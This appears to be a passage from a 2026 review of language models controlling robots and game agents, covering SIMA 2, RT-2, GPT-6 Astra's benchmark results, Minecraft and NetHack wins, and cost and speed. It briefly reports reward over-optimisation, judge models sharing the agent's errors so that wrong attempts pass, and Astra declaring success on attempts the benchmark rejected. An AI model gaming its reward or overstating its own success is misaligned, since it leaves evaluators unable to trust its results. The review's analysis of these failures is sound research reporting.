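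The reward also worked for an object that neither the policy nor the reward model had trained on. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the blocks with a toy banana, which spins if pushed in the wrong place. Two robots learned in about eight hours to push it at the middle or the tips. General training on images and text together seems to have been important, because reward models without it produced worse policies in simulated tests with blocks.

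The predictions still depend on what the cameras show. In a simulated version of the peg task, no camera could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a reward based on the simulator's true state. They also found that success could peak and then fall as training continued, which they suspect was due to over-optimising the reward.

### Errors that the models share

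In SIMA 2, the task setter, agent and judge are all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the task setter mistakes a torch for a campfire and tells the agent to put out the campfire. If the agent puts out the torch and the judge makes the same mistake, the attempt gets a high score. The agent learns to associate the wrong object with the instruction, and nothing in the loop reveals the error.

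How much this matters depends on how often the judge shares the task setter's mistakes. Suppose 10% of instructions contain such a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a fifth of the attempts at those instructions, 2% of all the agent's attempts are wrongly accepted. If it shares the task setter's mistake every time, the figure could reach 10%. Testing the judge on tasks that people wrote would not reveal the difference, because those tasks would not contain the task setter's mistakes.

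In SOAR, CogVLM can use the same question to propose a task and to judge it, so one error can affect both roles. If it mistakes a block beside the bowl for one inside it, it will not propose putting the block in the bowl from that position, and it will count an attempt that leaves it there as a success. In SIMA 2, a mistaken score can also affect later practice. If the judge overrates the agent's crafting, the task setter may set fewer crafting tasks.

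One method tested in *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of video games for studying self-improvement, has a single model, Gemma-4-31B, propose a task, attempt it and judge the attempt. If the model considers the attempt successful, it tries again from an altered starting position and saves any further successes for training. The second attempt helps to exclude lucky successes, but it helps less with misjudged ones because the same model judges both attempts.

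An outside check can catch errors that all the models share. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that training models on their own attempts already works for tasks with verifiable answers. It also describes PEAR, a system that trains a 27-billion-parameter model on task success in simulation, without demonstrations. The trained model succeeded in 60% of trials on a real two-armed robot that was not used in training, while the original model succeeded in none. But such training needs a reliable test of success for every task. New games rarely come with one, so SIMA 2's loop uses a model as the judge.

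## Language models that choose the actions themselves

In SIMA 2's loop, the agent that receives the instructions is a language model that produces the key presses directly. Developers can get a language model to choose actions by training it further on actions, as Google DeepMind did with SIMA 2, or by leaving it unchanged and giving it a way to send commands, such as a function that moves a robot's gripper to a chosen point. Either way, there is no separate policy between the model's output and the movement, so a mistake about what the agent can perceive, do or verify leads directly to a wrong action.

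### Training a language model to act

Carta, Romac and colleagues took the training route in 2023 with GLAM, a method they introduced in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves around a version of the grid world BabyAI that describes everything in text. The prompt lists six possible actions, such as "turn left" and "go forward", followed by the goal and a description of what is in view, for example a red ball two steps ahead. Like SayCan, GLAM reads off the probability p that the language model gives to the words of each action. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

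π(a | s, g) = p(a | prompt) / Σ p(a′ | prompt)

where the sum covers all six actions. If the model gives "go forward" a probability of 0.02, "turn left" and "turn right" 0.01 each, and the other three almost nothing, the agent goes forward half the time.

SayCan adds a separate feasibility estimate, whereas GLAM changes the language model itself through reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded for reaching the goal, so actions that don't help it get there become less probable. After about 250,000 steps of practice, FLAN-T5, a Google model with 780 million parameters, succeeded about 80% of the time. A similar network without the language training learned far more slowly. Knowledge from text therefore sped up learning, although the model still needed practice to use it.

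The trained model did well with object names absent from its training, but badly when Carta and colleagues translated the task into French. Its learned behavior still depended on particular wording. GLAM also leaves out perception, because a program describes every scene accurately.

RT-2 extended this approach to camera images and real robots, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. It represents actions as tokens, in the same way as words (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, 2026). Brohan, Brown and colleagues, who introduced RT-2 in 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps so that a whole number could represent the movement. They then trained a VLM on robot demonstrations mixed with ordinary images and text.

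RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time in unfamiliar settings, roughly twice as often as RT-1, a smaller policy trained mainly on robot data. It could also follow instructions that no demonstration covered, such as moving an object to the number that answers a sum. The general training added no new movements, however, so the robot could apply a familiar grasp or push to a new object but couldn't perform a motion missing from its demonstrations. RT-2 narrowed the perception mismatch much more than the affordance mismatch.

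Training on actions can also damage abilities the model already had. *SIMA 2* cites earlier work in which training on action data alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation. To prevent this, the SIMA Team mixed gameplay data with Gemini's ordinary training data, much as Brohan and colleagues had done. The table shows how SIMA 2's scores on three tests of general ability differ from those of the original Gemini Flash-Lite model.

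| Test | After imitating gameplay | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These percentages are shares of the original score, so a loss of 25.5% would lower a score of 60 to about 45. *SIMA 2* describes the losses as minor. That is fair for coding but understates the losses in mathematics and science, where the final model lost between a seventh and a fifth of its score. The partial recovery in mathematics may be due to chance, because the AIME is a short exam.

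SIMA 2 kept much of its base model's general ability in a form it could use. It follows instructions in French, German, Mandarin and even emojis, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. Its base model is far more capable than GLAM's FLAN-T5, which probably explains why SIMA 2 coped with a change of language and GLAM's agent did not. In Minecraft, which it had never trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories tested, compared with two for its predecessor.

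### An unchanged model as the robot's policy

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, without training it on robot control for the test. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, a higher average than any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a 0.88% success rate through the same interface. Less than a year earlier, training on actions had looked necessary because untuned Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the SIMA Team's game tasks.

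At each turn, the model receives three camera images, the positions of both arms and a written history of the attempt. It then either gives up or requests a new position, angle and opening for one or both grippers. Ordinary software rejects targets the arm cannot reach, works out the joint movements for the others and reports how far from the target the gripper ended up. This software contains no learned policy and no ready-made skills such as "pick up", so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra has to come from the models.

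The comparison with the public policies is less controlled, because the language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and nobody reran the public policies with equivalent text. The results behind the average are also very uneven. The table compares success rates with those of DM0.5, the best public policy.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
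| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average of the five | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 does better than Astra in three of the five categories, and would lead it by 23.7% to 20.4% if the benchmark left out open-ended instructions. Astra's first place therefore depends on tasks where much of the difficulty is working out what to do. Astra succeeded 40% of the time at solving an equation with objects on the table and 60% at arranging digits to make the largest number, while no public policy reached 5% on either. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, while the best policy succeeded 59% of the time.

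One task, a step from mahjong, separates understanding from execution especially clearly. The robot has to find the tile in its collection that matches the one its opponent has played. Astra could identify the right tile but completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best public policy completed 90%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate three other weaknesses with recorded attempts in which Astra missed a moving object on a conveyor belt, failed to pass something from one hand to the other, and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. These failures may be partly due to the interface, which makes the model wait for each movement to end before it sees the result and gives it no depth measurements. Zhou and colleagues used a different interface and got a similar overall result on RoboDojo, 26.92%. They also designed tasks that have simple instructions but require the robot to move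 and rotate an object precisely at the same time. Astra succeeded at only 11.1% of those.

In 340 matched attempts, showing Astra a demonstration from another arrangement of the same task lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was written in words. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new arrangement, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

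Astra made better use of its own mistakes. In eight attempts with the direction of every coordinate reversed, it still picked up the object four times. In one of these, it checked the wrist camera, reported that it had confused forward with back, and moved the other way. This result is only suggestive, because Astra could already solve all eight arrangements and the permitted range of each coordinate hinted at the reversal. Still, a planner that directs a separate policy usually cannot make this kind of correction, because it never handles coordinates.

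#### Whether other models share the profile

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models through the same interface on another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came third and fourth on a leaderboard that also includes trained robot policies. Astra scored 0.99 out of 1 for following instructions, higher than every listed policy. On general manipulation, such as pouring and scooping, the four language models scored between 0.39 and 0.47, while the listed policies scored between 0.63 and 0.66. The gap between understanding a task and carrying it out therefore occurs in more than one model and on more than one benchmark.

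Most of the manipulation failures that Huang and colleagues examined came from misjudging how to handle an object, such as where to hold a pot. Explicit advice on handling improved grasping in a case study. These failures are a finer kind of affordance mismatch than those SayCan was built to prevent. The model picks an action the robot can perform, such as lifting a pot, but chooses a grip that will not hold it.

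### From simulation to physical arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots but stopped early because it repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one fully succeeded, at stacking bowls. These attempts were selected from an unfinished test, so they don't give a reliable success rate. They do show that a language model can choose unsafe points when software checks only whether the arm can reach them.

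Later tests went better. For *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built matching simulated and real versions of 16 household tasks and grouped the tasks by the kind of contact they require. Astra attempted each version three times.

| What the task requires | Example | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable grip and good alignment | Hanging up a hat | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
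| Controlled force as well | Opening and closing a drawer | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Controlled force while changing grip | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The number of successes was the same in the two settings on ten tasks and differed by one on the other six. With so few attempts, this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the weaknesses found in simulation are real. On the hardest tasks, Astra often made some progress, such as turning a cap part of the way, but then got no further.

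*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison on physical arms. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. A safeguard limited how far an arm could move in one action. Each attempt was scored by the share of the task completed. In the safe task, for example, putting one of three objects in the safe earned 25%, and closing the lid with all three inside earned 100%.

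The best models averaged between 45% and 48%, and full completion was fairly rare. They mostly made steady progress and then ran out of actions or made a mistake they could not undo, such as squeezing the pen's lid so that it shot out of reach.

In the bowl-stacking task, the stronger models differed from the weaker ones in how they checked their grip. The bowls are too wide to grip except by the wall, which is so thin that the gripper's sensor gives nearly the same reading whether or not it is holding one. The only reliable check is to lift the gripper and look, which the five stronger models did consistently. They completed the task in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker models often misread the sensor and let go of bowls they were already holding, and none completed the task in more than 25% of attempts. Much of the progress therefore came from better verification, the step where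 Wei and colleagues had found that extra information helped most.

Scores rose quickly between models released in July and October 2026. Leet and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of score against release date, using only the models that set a new record. The line implies that scores double every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days.

That figure is based on about three months of results and a handful of record-setting models. It also depends on whether Google's Gemini 4 Argon counts as one of them, because it beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 percentage points. Excluding it lowers the estimate to about 42 days. The interval reflects chance variation between attempts, not uncertainty about whether the trend will last. The trend cannot last long on this benchmark, because one more doubling from 48% would bring the score almost to its maximum.

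GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the videos of the attempts. Leet and colleagues report no check of its grades against human ones. Such judges often miss setbacks, but the scoring rule avoids this problem because an attempt keeps credit for the furthest stage it reached, even if the robot later undoes it. Scores would still be inflated if the judge gave credit for the wrong object.

### Planning and acting on the same benchmark

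These studies compare language models with policies trained on demonstrations. A harder comparison is between a language model that does everything itself and the same model directing a trained policy. RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated table-top tasks, nearly allows this comparison. The tasks require memory, such as remembering which container hides a cube after the containers have been swapped.

In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the gripper commands itself and succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts. Chen, Fang and Liu had used Astra to plan for a VLA trained on RoboMME, while a learned monitor detected when each step was complete, and reported a 79.1% success rate. The best trained system on the leaderboard reached 60.8%.

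The two systems also differ in what the model sees, how much of the attempt it retains and how the robot carries out commands, so the 13-point gap does not show that planners should choose the actions themselves. Jedlicki and colleagues provide a more informative comparison. They had Astra choose skills from a list and point to an object, and a program with full access to the simulator then performed the chosen skill on that object.

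| What GPT-6 Astra does | Success |
|---|---|
| Chooses skills, with one image per 1.5 seconds | 77.8% |
| Chooses skills, with more frequent images on five tasks and one corrected prompt | 92.3% |
| Commands every gripper position, with frequent images | 92.1% |

With only occasional images, Astra missed brief events such as the swap. The original prompt for one task also gave the wrong state for the gripper after a button press. Once Jedlicki and colleagues had fixed both problems, Astra did as well when it moved the gripper itself as when a near-perfect program moved it. On these tasks, Astra was limited by the information it received. The same changes hardly helped GPT-4o, whose score rose from 30.8% to 31.9%, so the extra information is useful only to a model that can interpret it.

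One sentence in the prompt had an even larger effect. The front camera faces the robot, so left and right appear reversed. In an earlier run, Astra read the directions from the image and failed all 50 attempts at a task that involved swinging an object from side to side. After the researchers explained the reversal in the prompt, it succeeded in all 50. They made this change and some others after seeing results on the test tasks, so 92.1% is probably a little higher than Astra would score on new tasks of the same kind.

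RoboMME requires little precision, which helps explain why Astra does much better on it than on RoboDojo. Of Astra's 63 failures on RoboMME, 46 came from two tasks. In one, the robot has to push a cube onto a target. Astra usually declared success with the gripper still closed or still holding the stick it had pushed with, which the benchmark rejects. In the other, the robot has to press a button as a moving cube crosses a target. Astra either pressed too late or touched the button while getting into position.

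### Writing programs to play games

A language model can also act by writing programs, as in Voyager. Its 2026 successors have gone much further. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the 27-hour run in which Google DeepMind's four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The researchers believe this is the first time AI agents have completed the game without help. They assigned no roles and supplied no plan, curriculum or skill library, all of which earlier Minecraft systems had relied on.

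The agents had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the dragon's dimension after about 13.5 hours. They then spent 13 hours destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon, and killed it within 40 minutes of breaking the last one. Most agents in 2023 failed at planning and crafting, but here both took less time than the fight, which needs quick reactions. The agents could keep trying after repeated losses because players in Minecraft come back to life and teammates could recover each other's belongings.

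The interface made the game much easier for the agents. They controlled their players through Mineflayer, a programming library that reports where blocks and creatures are and has commands for actions such as digging. A program can collect a log with a single command, instead of the 60 attack actions that Baker and colleagues' agents needed, and without having to recognise a tree from pixels. This removes most of the perception mismatch and greatly shortens the chain of actions. Faldor and colleagues also ran the game on its Easy setting.

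In another long run, the evaluation company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. It got further than any other AI system had by mid-September, but did not finish. Astra had put its most valuable items in a chest, and an exploding monster destroyed both the chest and the bed that marked where it would come back to life. It later spent several hours growing potatoes. The two runs used different models, and only the Gemini agents had teammates, so comparing the runs gives little evidence about any single cause. The loss of the chest shows how much a single accident can set back a run when one agent holds everything.

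Astra won NetHack, the game on which Klissarov and colleagues had tested Motif. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, the blogger Kenny (2026) reports that it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, in what appears to be the first recorded win by a language model. Astra wrote its own interface to the game, although Kenny had expected in January 2026 that a win would require one carefully built by hand. Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The interface included small programs for tedious actions, a way to send several moves at once and files that served as memory.

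Astra also had access to NetHack's source code, which gives the exact effect of every action. Because it could look up the rules, it had little need to guess them, so the win is weak evidence that the model can learn how an unfamiliar world works. NetHack also suits a language model unusually well, because the screen consists of text characters and the game waits for each move.

### Speed, cost and reactivity

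Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds to make each decision on RoboMME. The simulator paused during that time, which few real environments would do. In one attempt at the button task, the robot had to press the button six seconds after the start. On a real table, that moment would have passed before Astra made its first decision. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues mention Helix, a system for humanoid robots whose fast controller issues 200 commands a second, or about 3,700 in the average time Astra took to make one decision.

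Waiting can cause physical problems too. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest in Leet and colleagues' test, but its reasoning took so long that the arms sometimes overheated from holding themselves up, which ended the attempt.

In the same test, the fastest version of Astra completed one stage of a task every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 per stage, while the cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took 4.2 minutes and cost $0.38. At those rates, putting three objects in a safe and closing it would take about four and a half minutes and cost $18 with Astra, or take 17 minutes and cost $1.50 with Gemini. These times and costs are averages that include failures. Between July and September 2026, the best speed rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest cost fell by a factor of 6.2, though no single model achieved both.

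If this continues, cost may soon stop being a reason to keep a separate controller for slow tasks such as tidying a table. It will remain a reason for repetitive work, where a trained policy can perform the same movement thousands of times without the cost of new reasoning each time. Reaction time is a stronger reason to keep a separate controller. A model that looks, thinks and then moves would be too slow to catch a slipping object even if the 18 seconds were cut to 1.8.

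The fast part can be something other than a VLA. The SIMA Team built SIMA 2 on the small Flash-Lite model because a larger one would have reacted too slowly, then had the larger Gemini Pro give it instructions every so often. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a picture guide. HomeBody uses ready-made skills as the fast part.

A language model can also write a program to control fast movements instead of choosing each movement itself. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to make two simulated robotic hands play the piano. Astra wrote a program that sent commands to the fingers 20 times a second, and improved it over repeated attempts. On a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program scored 0.90 out of 1 for playing the right notes, about the same as a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 0.89. On a harder excerpt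 from Chopin, the score was only 0.60 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program played a C major scale well without any changes but did much worse on a D major scale, which uses black keys, so a new piece may require another round of attempts.
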